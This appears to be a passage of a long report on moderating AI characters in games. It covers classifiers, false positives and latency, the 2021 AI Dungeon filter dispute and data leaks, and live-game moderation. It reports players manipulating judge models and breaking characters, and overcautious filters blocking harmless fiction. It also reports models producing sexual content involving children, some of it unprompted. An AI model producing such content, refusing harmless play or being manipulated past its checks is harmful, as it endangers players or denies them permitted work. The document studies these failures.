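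If 100 players in a match each hold a quick typed chat with a character, the studio would need 50 approvers working at full capacity, or 100 at half capacity. Each reply would still arrive at least 15 seconds late. The approver's memory is the limit in play by post, even though that format looks much easier. Nobody can keep track of 120 stories, and an approver who has forgotten the story can check little beyond the language.

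A human host can oversee more players by approving only the consequences in the game and letting the dialogue go out without approval. The castle gatekeeper might chat freely, while the host decides whether the gate opens. If each player asks for entry once every ten minutes, and the host needs a minute to read the exchange and decide, one host could serve at most ten players, and perhaps five comfortably. The host could catch an unfair ruling, but the player would already have seen anything offensive the gatekeeper said.

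## Automated checks between the model and the players

A human host can follow five players but not five thousand, so larger games use software to check most of the dialogue. People still decide what the software looks for, what confidence threshold it uses to block a line, and what players hear instead. They make these choices in advance, and each one applies to every conversation in the game.

### Instructions and filters

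The simplest limit is a sentence in the persona prompt. A developer can tell a castle gatekeeper never to discuss religion, or to answer in ten words or fewer. Epic Games advises developers to keep these descriptions short and to repeat essential details so that the model picks them up. This works well enough for a character's voice, but a model that needs a safety rule repeated can also miss it.

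The review by Mian and colleagues found that few researchers go further than such instructions. They searched three academic databases for work from January 2022 to February 2026. Two reviewers screened 377 papers and kept 50, then dropped eight with low quality scores. Of the remaining 42, two had guardrails running during play, one sent text through a moderation service and two had people review the design. One of the two guardrail projects was a game for teaching children about safety, and nobody had tested it against hostile players. In another reviewed study, players of the mystery game Vaudeville deliberately broke its characters and told one another what worked.

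The figure of two in 42 describes research prototypes. Only 20 of the papers concern characters that players talk to, and many of the others are about programs that learn to play Minecraft. The search also left out companies' technical reports. The large commercial platforms do more, and both Fortnite and Roblox check text outside the prompt.

Automated checks use classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, in this case allowed and forbidden. An input classifier checks the player's message and can stop a request before the model answers it. An output classifier checks the reply, because a harmless question can still produce a bad answer. It works better if it also has the question. For example, "Yes, whenever you like" is a good reply to a player who asks to visit the market, but a dangerous one if the player wants to stop taking their medicine.

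### Roblox Guard

Roblox is a platform where people build games for one another, and many of its players are children. In 2025 it began letting developers' games request text from a language model, for characters such as quest-givers. According to Roblox's *[Beta] Introducing Text Generation API*, the developer writes the persona prompt, and Roblox monitors that prompt, what players type and what the model writes. Roblox holds the developer responsible for an abusive reply only if the developer's prompt or code caused it. According to Roblox's *Generative AI*, developers who connect an outside model are responsible for its output and must still send the text through Roblox's chat service.

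At launch, Roblox also told developers to show each reply only to the player who asked for it. This crude precaution means that a line the filter misses reaches one person instead of everyone on the server, but it also prevents a GM from talking to a whole group.

The filter is Roblox Guard 1.0, which Roblox announced in July 2025. It is a language model with eight billion parameters, small by current standards, that decides whether a prompt or a reply breaks a policy. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* that the policy is part of the model's input, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the model. An operator might, for example, allow talk about dating in a product for adults and forbid it in one for children. The model outputs only true or false, so people control it mainly through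 the wording of the policy.

To test it, Roblox staff provoked a language model into bad behaviour and collected 2,872 exchanges. Three policy experts labelled each reply, and a label counted if two of them agreed. Nandwana and colleagues report the results as F1 scores. F1 combines recall, the share of bad replies that the filter catches, with precision, the share of flagged replies that really are bad:

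F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Roblox Guard scored 79.6 per cent, against 66.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.5 for Meta's Llama Guard 3. Its lead depended on training with synthetic examples generated from Roblox's own policies, and a version trained without them scored 20.3. A studio that downloads another company's filter to enforce its own rules should probably expect a score closer to 20 than to 80.

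Roblox Guard's results on other organisations' tests were mixed. It came first of seven models on a collection of real messages to chatbots, with 79.1 per cent, and last on OpenAI's moderation test, with 70.3 per cent. It also scored lower than five of the other six models on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts for detecting excessive caution. This weakness matters in games because an overcautious check could block harmless fiction, such as a villain's threat or an apothecary selling poison.

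An overall score is also a poor measure of the rarest and worst failures. Roblox's test set has 124 examples about illegal or regulated goods, but only 23 about suicide and self-harm and 14 about child exploitation. A filter could miss half of the 37 examples in those last two categories, and its overall score would hardly change.

Roblox has not published a successor to version 1.0, which its model page still offered in May 2026. That August, PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* described open safety models that instead detect personal information, early signs of child endangerment, and abuse in players' voice chat.

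### Rare bad lines and false alarms

Suppose AI characters produce 100,000 lines in a day, and 100 of them are bad. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the bad lines and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the good ones would stop 99 bad lines and about 500 good ones. Roughly five of every six lines it stopped would be harmless.

Such a filter would be excellent. The false positives outnumber the catches only because bad lines are so rare. In Roblox's test set, 892 of the 2,872 examples break a rule, or almost a third, so the same filter would look much more precise there than in a game.

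Published error rates are worse than the ones in the illustration. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports that the latest version of its open voice classifier catches 61 per cent of violations when it wrongly flags one per cent of acceptable speech. This classifier checks speech from players, not AI characters. The 61 per cent is an average weighted by each language's use on Roblox, so it could hide poor results in the less common languages. Nandwana and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against those of human experts and found that it caught 90 per cent of violations but wrongly flagged 9.3 per cent of acceptable examples.

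Here are all three pairs of rates applied to the same imaginary day:

| Error rates | Bad lines caught | Bad lines missed | Good lines flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative filter | 99 | 1 | About 500 |
| Voice classifier (Roblox) | 61 | 39 | About 1,000 |
| GPT-4o as a labeller (Nandwana and colleagues) | 90 | 10 | About 9,300 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for a game, since most conversations with a shopkeeper are about things like the price of swords and are unlikely to break any rule. Even so, a filter that interrupted one reply in eleven would make a character almost unusable.

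Many classifiers return a score, and someone has to choose the score at which a line is blocked. A lower threshold blocks more harmful lines but also more harmless ones. Choosing it takes judgment as well as mathematics, because it depends on how many harmless jokes are worth losing to block one slur. It also makes sense to set a separate threshold for each kind of harm. A studio might accept hundreds of false alarms to block one reply that encourages self-harm, but hardly any to block a mild swear word such as "damn".

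In Fortnite, Epic decides how strict the filters are. *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* describes filters that hold characters to Epic's rules for developers, and the programming reference for personas lists no setting that would let a developer adjust them. That is sensible for a platform with many young players, since a careless developer can't switch the protection off. But it also means that the developer, who knows the story best, can't loosen the filter for a pirate who is meant to be rude. A studio that runs its own model can set its own thresholds, and is responsible for them.

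Whoever sets a threshold needs to see its effects. In July 2026, Epic Games' *41.30 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes* announced two measures for developers with AI characters on their islands, the share of players who talk to the characters and how often they do so. Neither measure counts blocked lines. If false positives kept cutting off the castle gatekeeper, his developer would see players talking to him less and might well rewrite his personality instead of adjusting the threshold.

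At 15 seconds each, one person could review the 599 flagged lines in the illustration in two and a half hours, while reading all 100,000 lines would take more than 400. The reviewer could then loosen any rule that keeps catching harmless lines. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged lines would have only about a one per cent chance of including the missed line, so staff will mostly learn of misses from players. Either kind of review requires the game to keep a record of conversations, which players may reasonably dislike.

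### Checking what players try to do

CriticaLLM's judge model checks things that a filter for offensive language can't, like whether a character is close enough to a chest to open it. The judge receives the proposed action and a description of the room and of what the character can see there, then answers a series of questions to reach a verdict. In a fight, an approved action still needs a good roll of a 20-sided die to succeed.

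Berlaimont and colleagues asked their nine players, all of whom had run into a refusal, whether the refusals were legitimate. Six answered "rather yes", and nobody gave an unqualified yes. Six thought the checks helped their immersion and three thought they didn't.

Berlaimont and colleagues take the refusals as a sign of how much the game needs a judge, because most of the players were playing fairly. The refusals could at least as plausibly show the opposite, since if fair players all ran into them, some were probably false positives. The two that the paper describes, which kept a girl from exploring alone and an archer from shooting at a ghost, certainly look like false positives. Five of the nine players also felt that the program tended to misunderstand what they were trying to do. Attempts to manipulate the judge usually failed, though they worked much more often on some models than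 on others, and six players thought the checks were fairly easy to get around.

Developers could find errors like the sexist refusal before release by submitting a few hundred actions twice, changing only the character's sex, and looking for pairs with different verdicts. Excessive literalness is harder to test for, because a fantasy game has to allow some impossible things and forbid others. Berlaimont and colleagues suggest better prompts or further training.

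Letting people overrule the judge might be simpler. CriticaLLM already gives the player a reason for each refusal, but the paper describes no way to appeal. In a group game, the other players could vote to let the archer shoot. A vote would take a few seconds and restore some of the human judgement the group gave up when it replaced its GM.

Some rulings don't need a language model. CriticaLLM stores its map as a grid of squares, so ordinary code can measure the distance to a chest, and nothing a player says can change the result. Code could also require the dice rolls that models sometimes skipped when Chen and colleagues tested them on a horror game.

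### Limiting what the model can do

Structured output applies the same principle to the model's own decisions. Suppose a shopkeeper can offer a discount. If the discount field accepts only "none", "small" and "large", the model can choose the wrong one but can't give goods away for free. If the field accepts any whole number, a persuasive player may get a 100 per cent discount unless the game's code also sets a maximum. Of the 42 projects that Mian and colleagues reviewed, 33 used some kind of structured output, far more than used a safety filter.

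Fields that hold free text need more care. Epic Games lets developers show such text on billboards and in pop-up messages, so a developer who limits a character's speech to ten words could still let it display offensive text there.

A game can also ask the model for several replies and use the best one that passes the checks. AI Dungeon now selects among replies, and Berlaimont and colleagues mention an earlier automated GM, Fable Reborn, that scored candidate prompts for its story. Human evaluators found Fable Reborn's quality uneven. With spare replies, one false positive doesn't stop the conversation, because the game can use the next reply. But three candidates cost about three times as much to write and check, and all three may fail if the player's question caused the problem. Extra candidates also don't help when the filter fails to recognise a bad line. Fortnite's checks let an AI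 Darth Vader swear at players in 2025, and a second candidate wouldn't have helped if the first had already passed.

If every candidate fails, or the model takes too long, the game needs a fallback. Four of the projects in Mian and colleagues' review used a scripted reply or an idle animation, and Fortnite substitutes a canned message. A fallback line is the only line in the exchange that somebody has read in advance, so it deserves more attention than it usually gets. For example, "The gate is noisy today. Ask me again" keeps a gatekeeper in character and invites another try, while a stiff refusal to discuss "these things" makes an innocent player wonder what they did wrong.

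One fallback won't suit every case. If a player mentions suicide, the game should replace the in-character joke with a separate message that drops the character's voice and tells the player where to get help. The studio should preferably write this message with professional advice. The game should also remove rejected lines from the model's history, or the character may refer to something that nobody heard.

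### How long players have to wait

Automated checks delay the model's replies. Nandwana and colleagues ran Roblox Guard ten times on a rented server and found that it took an average of 0.87 seconds to check one exchange. If a game checks the input, waits one second for the model to write a reply, and then checks the output, the player waits about 2.7 seconds. Checking the input while the model writes reduces this to about 1.9 seconds, and the game discards the reply if the input turns out to be forbidden.

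Models have become much faster than the ones Mian and colleagues found in the literature. Only seven of their 42 papers gave measured times, and the waits of 2.6 to 15 seconds came from models that are now old. The *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures the wait before a voice model's first sound. Google's Gemini 4 Live takes 0.39 seconds, Grok Voice 3.0 takes 0.81, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 take 1.24 and 1.34. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the older ones, which timed complete responses, some of which involved writing program code. But adding a check as slow as Roblox Guard's to a 0.39-second wait would more than triple it.

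Live games can be slower than these tests. Wert's *[Persona] Processing time for replies too long, players leave*, a bug report on Fortnite's AI characters, gives an expected wait of one to three seconds, but one tester waited up to ten seconds, and occasionally no reply came. Epic could not reproduce the problem and closed the report.

Players may not need the fastest possible reply. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that people generally preferred voice models that started speaking sooner. But on its current leaderboard, Gemini 3.8 Live has a much higher preference rating than Gemini 4 Live, even though it takes 1.18 seconds to start. These ratings come from conversations in which a voice agent carries out a task, and a player in the middle of a fight may be less patient. Still, they suggest that a studio can add half a second of delay for safety checks without ruining a character.

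A spoken reply can start sooner if the game checks it sentence by sentence instead of all at once. Suppose a gatekeeper's reply has four sentences of ten words each. The model finishes one sentence every half second, a check takes 0.9 seconds, and producing the voice takes no time. The gatekeeper starts to speak after 2.9 seconds if the game waits to check the whole reply, but after 1.4 seconds if it checks each sentence separately. He then needs about four seconds to say the first sentence, which is enough time to check the second, so the player notices only the delay from the first check.

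When a game checks a reply one sentence at a time, a sentence can seem harmless until the next one changes its meaning. "I know what to do with people from the eastern village" could lead to an offer to feed them or a call to kill them. The game can check each new sentence together with everything before it and block the call to kill, but the player has already heard the opening. Checking by sentence also gives the filter more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of sentences, and those errors are independent, it will interrupt about two per cent of four-sentence replies.

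Fortnite's system lets a character start speaking before moderation finishes. This avoids even the wait for that first check, but increases the risk that players hear something moderation would have blocked. A developer who wants to check the whole reply can hide some of the delay by having the gatekeeper say a pre-approved line, such as "Halt! Who goes there?", while the check runs.

The choice is easier in written games, because a player used to waiting for a human GM to type will hardly notice another second. The game can hold back the whole reply until the check is complete. At launch, Roblox's text service could not send a reply a few words at a time, so checking the whole reply first was the natural way to use it.

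## The AI Dungeon filter dispute of 2021

In April 2021, players of AI Dungeon, a text-based game, complained that a new filter blocked harmless stories and that staff could read the private stories it flagged. Delay was not what upset them. Latitude, the small Utah company behind the game, had switched the filter on without warning because OpenAI, which supplied its language models, had demanded action against sexual content involving children.

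### Before the filter

Latitude launched AI Dungeon in December 2019. According to Utah Business, 100,000 people played it in the first week and more than a million within six weeks. The player types an action, the model writes what happens next, and the story goes on for as long as the player likes. Nobody else could see a story unless the player shared it.

Sexual content caused trouble almost immediately. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that some players came to value the model's fluency with sexual content, while others got it without asking, for example when they tried to mount a dragon to travel. Within days of the launch, Latitude co-founder Nick Walton wrote on Reddit that several players had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable". In the first months, players also reported that the model sometimes wrote children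 into sexual scenes.

Latitude's early remedies were weak. It added an optional safe mode that removed replies containing certain words, but some players found that this improved the erotic writing, because the model used euphemisms instead. Players also noticed another filter that, for a while in 2020, changed the word "rape" to "respect". In July 2020 the game moved to GPT-3, a much more capable model, which Latitude had trained further on AI Dungeon data. OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but not Latitude.

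In February 2021 Walton told Utah Business that Latitude would rather help players avoid content they didn't want than restrict what they wrote. Tabletop groups do much the same when they set their own lines and veils. This approach works well for content that troubles only the people playing, but it doesn't resolve objections from people outside the game who think the content shouldn't exist at all.

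### OpenAI's demand

OpenAI and Latitude give different, though possibly compatible, accounts of who raised the problem. OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 a new monitoring system showed some players typing words that led the game to generate stories of sexual encounters involving children. Latitude writes in *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that it started the conversation with OpenAI. OpenAI then asked for immediate action. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Wired that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one".

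According to Latitude, OpenAI gave it the choice of building its own filter in a very short time or adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sexual content in general and fantasy violence. OpenAI's filter would have been nearly unusable in a game about fighting monsters. OpenAI was Latitude's only supplier of language models, and Latitude believed the game might have to shut down if it did not comply.

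Latitude began what it called a test of the filter on 26 April. Some players first learned of it from an error message reading "The AI doesn't know what to say." In a blog post the next day, Latitude defined the forbidden material as sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy content about characters who merely appear to be minors. Screen Rant (2021) quotes the company as promising both "freedom of thought and expression" and "zero tolerance" for this material. Latitude said it would still allow consensual adult content, violence and profanity. It also admitted that it had given no notice, even to its community moderators.

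### What the filter caught, and who saw it

The filter soon became notorious for flagging the phrase "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes how it flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player used a swear word. It also stopped the same player, in the role of a mother, from hugging her children goodbye before work. TechSpot found a Reddit user whom the filter had flagged for writing "Did you find that stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy?"

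Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the filter as a blocklist, a list of forbidden words or phrases, and these mistakes fit that description. Players also posted screenshots of material the filter should have blocked but didn't. Changing the list could only reduce one kind of mistake by increasing the other, so Latitude needed a filter that took a sentence's meaning into account.

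Latitude published no error rate for the filter, and screenshots from angry players don't establish how often it was wrong. The company later conceded that false positives made it hard to write stories, even for players who understood the rules. Some players also noticed the filter blocking stories about bestiality, which was outside its announced purpose. This gave some support to the prediction of a Discord user who accepted the ban on underage content but expected the censorship to expand.

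Latitude's staff could also review private stories that the filter flagged. The company said on Discord that a reviewer would stop reading if the filter had made a mistake. If the flag looked correct, the reviewer "may look at the user's other stories" for further violations. Walton told Vice that there were very few cases and that a developer checked each one.

Latitude's roughly 20 employees could not have read every story. The adventures that players started over four days that April contained about 12 million actions, including the model's turns. At five seconds an action, reading them all in four days would have taken more than 500 people working eight hours a day. The filter therefore determined whose stories the staff opened, and each false positive could expose a harmless private story to a stranger.

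Latitude's staff had previously banned players whom they found generating sexual content about children, but the first version of the new filter banned players automatically. Latitude admits that some of these automatic bans were wrong. A reader commenting on Techdirt's case study complained that sending the model's own text back to it to continue the story could trigger a ban.

Players retaliated with poor reviews. The game's rating on the Google Play store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 within about three weeks. An unofficial Discord server became so busy that its moderators effectively closed it so they could sleep. A rival called NovelAI, which planned to use a model outside OpenAI's control, gained more than 6,000 members on its Discord server in a few days, before it had a game to offer. The store rating doesn't show how many reviewers were angry about wrongly flagged text and how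 many about privacy, but some would probably have tolerated a clumsy filter if nobody had been reading their stories.

### Two leaks

Players had another reason to worry about privacy. On 18 April, eight days before the filter appeared, a security researcher found that outsiders could download unpublished stories from AI Dungeon's servers at about 1,000 requests a minute. The researcher had reported the same flaw once before, and it had come back after Latitude fixed it. The researcher told Latitude again on 19 April, waited for a repair, and then published the *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021) during the filter dispute to put pressure on the company.

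The report includes an analysis of 188,000 adventures, based only on what players typed. In 31.4 per cent of them, a player had used words the researcher considered unambiguously sexual. Adding words with a possible innocent meaning raised the share to 46.3 per cent. The researcher called these minimum figures because the list of words was incomplete. They could also be too high, because a single word was enough to count a whole adventure, and the filter had much the same weakness. The researcher warned that a thief could use the stories for blackmail, and even a considerably lower figure would put a great many people at risk.

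Latitude took far too long to tell the people affected. Gizmodo Australia reported that the company notified them nearly six months after the breach, and that the researcher had obtained unpublished stories, usernames, and invitation codes for multiplayer games. Latitude believes that nobody else used the flaw, and the researcher reported deleting the stories.

The second leak came from the effort to detect forbidden content. On 27 May, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor for a company called Taskup. OpenAI was paying a vendor to label examples of sexual text involving children, and the vendor was using Taskup. According to Latitude, OpenAI had shared AI Dungeon stories for this work without Latitude's knowledge or permission. OpenAI stopped sending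 samples to the vendor after the leak.

The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player. Nobody published it. Latitude thinks the player may have typed real names and places into a story. Removing the username before sending text to a reviewer would not have removed such details.

Latitude was again slow to tell players. It blames poor legal advice and the need for OpenAI to approve its public statements. Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* notes that people often treat the two leaks as one incident, but they need different remedies. Better security would have prevented the first, whether or not Latitude moderated stories. The second happened because people were reading stories to build a safety system. Players had been arguing about whether to trust Latitude's staff, without knowing that a contractor several companies removed from Latitude could also read their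 stories.

### Text that players hadn't written

Players then found unsafe material in the data that Latitude had used to adapt the model to adventure stories. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model. The company says it later found that OpenAI's underlying model also contained unsafe data. The AI kept producing forbidden content, and some players were banned for text they hadn't written.

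The claim about OpenAI's data comes from Latitude, which has an obvious interest in sharing the blame. But players had been reporting since the game's first months, long before the filter dispute, that the model introduced children into sexual scenes unprompted. It was wrong to assume that a forbidden scene proved the player had bad intent.

*The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) criticises Latitude for putting all the responsibility on players for text that its own system had helped to write. Latitude also policed players before checking its training data, which was the wrong order. *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* (2024), from the child-protection group Thorn, lists keeping abuse material out of training data as the first step for companies that develop models. Clean data should have reduced the number of players who came across abuse scenes by accident, though it would not have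 stopped a player who was determined to write one.

### The August settlement

In May an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filter. Techdirt quotes a mid-August announcement from Latitude that the two companies had reached a better arrangement. If a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send the request to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player.

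A battle that was too violent for OpenAI's filter could continue on Latitude's model, subject to Latitude's narrower rules. OpenAI could therefore control what its own model wrote without deciding what everyone could play. Players whose requests went to Latitude's model had slower processing and lower performance.

Latitude also ended manual moderation that month. It had told players little about why staff were reading their stories, and later said OpenAI's rules had required this moderation. The company has since changed its main AI supplier, stopped depending on any single one, and apologised to the affected players.

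### The rules for private and published stories

Latitude now follows what it calls the Walls Approach, which limits what the AI may write but doesn't penalize players who run into those limits. According to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, private single-player stories never lead to flags, suspensions or bans, and nobody reviews cases where the AI hits a limit. If none of the candidate replies passes the filter, the game tells the player what happened and suggests ways to continue.

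Latitude's *What triggers the AI filter?* lists only one intended trigger, content "suggesting, promoting, or glorifying sexual exploitation of children". Latitude's *What is Private, Unlisted, and Published Content?* describes a filter against "extremist content". The discrepancy is probably due to loose wording, but a player who wants to write a thriller about terrorists could reasonably ask which description is right. After the 2021 dispute, Latitude should be more careful about such wording than most companies.

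Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* gives two exceptions to the promise that nobody reads private stories: staff may read a player's text if the player gives permission while asking for support, or attaches it to feedback about the AI. Latitude also encrypts stories on its servers, but a language model can't read encrypted text, so the system has to decrypt parts of a story and pass them to the model for each reply. Encryption helps protect stored stories from theft, but it can't by itself prevent another leak like the one in May 2021, which came from text that a supplier had received in readable form.

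The rules for published stories differ considerably from those for unpublished ones. Latitude's *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines* prohibit publishing sexual violence, incest or any sexual content involving minors. Sexual content set in a high school is prohibited even if a note claims that everyone is over 18. An AI tool rates each scenario (a starting situation for other people to play) as Everyone, Teen, Mature or Unrated, and a creator who disagrees can ask for a person to review the rating.

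Latitude's staff can delete a comment, change a rating, block a scenario or stop someone from publishing. They reserve complete bans for people who evade a restriction or commit especially serious or frequent violations. Human moderation suits published work much better than private stories, since the creator has chosen to show the work to others and can argue with the decision. The guidelines exempt unlisted stories made for personal use, even though anyone with the link can open them. That exemption makes sense for a story sent to a friend, but less so for a link posted to thousands of people.

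Latitude lets players choose what the AI may generate and, separately, what they see when browsing, because some people like writing explicit stories but don't want to come across other people's. Both settings are cautious by default.

The position in multiplayer games is less clear. Latitude's promise never to moderate private content covers only single-player stories, and its community guidelines apply to players' interactions with one another. But those guidelines cover public posts and exempt private adventures. Neither rule clearly covers a private game between four strangers, and a player would struggle to tell from the rules whether staff could ever read that game.

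The host has most of the immediate power. Latitude's *Do you support Multiplayer?*, from 2023, explains that only the host can remove or block a player, that the host's AI model settings apply to everyone, and that any number of people can join. A guest who dislikes where the story is going can object or leave, much like a player at a tabletop game, but the host may be a stranger and the group may not have discussed limits beforehand.

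Latitude still separates private from public content in Voyage, a newer role-playing game that it opened to everyone in August 2026. Its *Voyage Community Guidelines* are stricter about published worlds, which may not contain explicit sex even between adults. Other companies restrict private play more tightly. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of MythmakeRPG, a small service with an AI game master, bans users from creating sexual content about minors, even as fiction, and warns that the company may report it to the authorities.

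### What each side got right

OpenAI had a good reason to refuse. Someone who writes a disturbing scene in a notebook uses only their own words, but OpenAI's model was writing the scenes in AI Dungeon. A player's right to imagine something does not oblige a company to write it for them. OpenAI's timing is harder to defend, since it had let Latitude operate without its filters for nine months and then wanted a solution almost immediately. Its failure to keep control of the stories it sent for labelling is even harder to excuse.

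Latitude had few employees and only one supplier, and refusing the supplier's demands on principle might have ended the game for everyone. Reading flagged stories is also an obvious way to find out why a filter is misfiring. But urgency doesn't explain the automatic bans, and writing an announcement on the first day would have taken an hour.

The players who objected to surveillance in interviews with Vice accepted that Latitude had to moderate, and most objectors were not defending sexual content about children. One man used the game to explore fantasies about bondage and domination that his wife didn't share. Another had survived childhood sexual abuse and used AI Dungeon to work through it, because a player can pause or rewrite a scene at any moment. For that player, the new policy was like "suddenly revealing there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

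The survivor's case is difficult because such a story might contain the content the filter was meant to catch. A more accurate filter would be more likely to flag it, and a staff member would then read something close to a diary. The only evidence that the game helped is the player's own account, and Latitude now forbids published scenarios that claim to offer therapy. Still, it is easy to believe that the writing had some value to this player and that a stranger reading it would have done harm.

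The loss of privacy also affects people whose stories nobody ever opens. The security researcher pointed out that players now had to ask themselves whether each line was acceptable before typing it. Someone who thinks an employee might read a story will probably write more cautiously.

Supporters of blocking sexual content about children even in private fiction can argue that privacy protects what a person writes but does not entitle anyone to a machine that produces such content on request. Private stories are also easy to copy and share. And because the model sometimes introduced this material unprompted, limiting its output protects players who never wanted to see it, perhaps including some survivors of sexual abuse.

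People disagree about whether such fiction makes real abuse more or less likely. One commenter on Techdirt's case study suggested, without evidence, that it could reduce demand for real abuse material. The opposite view is at least as plausible. Latitude and OpenAI did not need to settle the question before acting, since a company can reasonably decline to generate this content because of what it depicts. That reason justifies blocking the model's reply, but reading the player's other stories requires further justification.

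The best such argument is that a private story might reveal a real child in danger, and staff who never look will miss it. Latitude accepts that risk under its present policy. The risk is serious, but searching a huge volume of fiction for a few real confessions would expose many innocent people, and reviewers often couldn't tell the confessions from the fiction.

### Four separate decisions

Much of the anger in 2021 came from treating four of Latitude's decisions as one: what to detect, what to block, who would read the flagged text and whom to punish. A company can be strict about one and lenient about another, as Latitude's change of policy shows.

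| Decision | Private stories in spring 2021 | Private single-player stories now |
|---|---|---|
| What to detect | Sexual content involving minors, with many false positives | Content promoting or glorifying sexual exploitation of children |
| What to block | The player's turn | The AI's reply, with other replies to try |
| Who reads it | Latitude's staff, and contractors labelling data for OpenAI | Nobody, unless the player shares it for support or feedback |
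| Whom to punish | The player, sometimes automatically | Nobody |

The filter mistook laptops for children and missed material it should have caught. Most of the other faults came from how people oversaw it. People at Latitude and OpenAI chose to launch it without notice, punish players before a person had checked the evidence, search through other stories after one correct flag, and send private text to outside companies.

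A more forgiving response to a flag would have prevented more of the harm than a more accurate filter. Even if the filter had never made a mistake, a Latitude employee might still have read the abuse survivor's story, the contractor could still have posted excerpts on 4chan, and players could still have received bans for scenes that the model introduced. If the filter had been just as inaccurate but had only made the game try another reply, with no report to staff and no ban, the player with the 8-year-old laptop would have lost a few seconds or, at worst, had to reword a sentence.

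The same choice about punishment came up in 2026 after users of X generated sexual images of children with its AI tool, Grok. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that the company first blamed users and threatened to suspend them. It promised only later to stop Grok from making sexualised images of people without their consent, according to The Record's *Elon Musk’s X says it will block Grok from making sexual images*. Punishment may be right for someone who deliberately and repeatedly seeks illegal material. But it comes after the model has produced the material, and a company that controls the model can often stop it from doing so.

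Under its present arrangement, Latitude can't learn from ordinary play how much forbidden content its filter misses. The company says that players rarely have trouble with its filters now, and it would probably hear about it if they did, since people complain when a filter blocks a harmless story. But a player who gets forbidden content on purpose has no reason to complain. Latitude could find out what the filter misses without reading private stories by having staff try to defeat it, or by asking volunteers to donate some of their stories.

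Users of other AI products still make both complaints that AI Dungeon's players made. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found anger at companies that tightened their limits on sexual, violent or emotionally intense role-play. It also classified 665 posts, about a fifth of the total, as being about risky or unwanted behaviour by the AI, including uninvited sexual advances. A single filter setting is unlikely to satisfy both groups, which is a good argument for letting players choose their own limits on content between adults.

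Suppliers' filters still cause trouble in ordinary adventures. When Jørgensen and colleagues tested their AI game master in 2025, OpenAI's filters spoiled some players' fights because descriptions of combat tend to be violent. The researchers suggest a studio could run its own model, with safeguards suited to its game and audience. That would also keep players' stories away from an outside supplier, unless the studio hired outsiders to read them.

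## Player reports, staff review and emergency fixes in live games

Online games had moderators long before their characters could improvise. Live operations staff, who run a game while people play it, already deal with players who insult, threaten or exploit one another. Epic has added AI characters to the menu Fortnite players use to report other problems. They are an awkward addition because moderators can't ban anyone when a character says something vile, as they can when a player is abusive.

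### How games moderate human players

Players talk far more than human moderators can follow. Roblox averages 97.8 million users a day, who send 6.1 billion chat messages and speak for 1.1 million hours daily, according to company figures quoted by Gameranx. Listening to one day's speech once would take about 157,000 people working seven hours each. Software therefore makes the first check. Roblox (2025) reported that its text filters handle more than 750,000 requests a second.

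The software also selects which cases people review. When someone uploads a hat or a sword to Roblox, a program examines pictures of it from several angles. It approves the item if nothing looks wrong, blocks it if it clearly breaks a rule, and sends doubtful cases to a human moderator. Roblox said in 2024 that its automated tools had become more accurate than people at simple, repetitive decisions, so its moderators could spend most of their time on harder cases. The moderators also handle appeals, train the software to recognize new slang, and take part in every critical investigation of matters such as extremism or child endangerment.

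Fortnite has a fairly complete process for handling complaints about human players. Epic Games' *Voice and Text Reporting in Fortnite* explains that a player's console or computer keeps the last five minutes of voice chat and deletes anything older. If someone submits a report, the device uploads those five minutes for a moderator to review. The person who complained gets a link to track the case. Epic notifies the accused player only if it acts, in an email that names the broken rule and links to an appeal. Epic deletes the clip after 14 days or when the punishment ends, whichever is later, and can keep reported text for up to a year.

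Since 29 November 2025, according to Epic Games' *Why did I receive a Text Reporting Update message notification in Fortnite*, software has reported suspected self-harm, child endangerment and threats of real violence to Epic without waiting for a player to complain. It scans public game chats and every text conversation that includes someone under 18. A moderator suspends the account's chat while a specialist team investigates, and the team then either lifts the suspension or bans the account and contacts the police. A wrongly suspected player temporarily loses chat, which seems fair because it lets moderators act before the investigation is over.

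Player reports make up a small part of what moderators see, at least at some companies. The EU *Digital Services Act* report from Unity, which makes a game engine and online services for games, lists about 3.2 million detections, of which 18,712 came from users. Roblox (2026) hopes that players will eventually report mainly new and unusual problems, which its software can then learn to detect. Players who never hear back will probably stop reporting. Roblox also planned an inbox where players can see what happened to each report, including those that led to no action.

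Published response times vary widely. Roblox said in the same statement to Gameranx's readers that it took a median of ten minutes to act on a notice of illegal content. That could be fast enough to affect a game still in progress, although half of the notices take longer and most complaints are about rudeness rather than crime. Unity took a median of 134 hours, more than five days, to close complaints about its own decisions, but it had only four.

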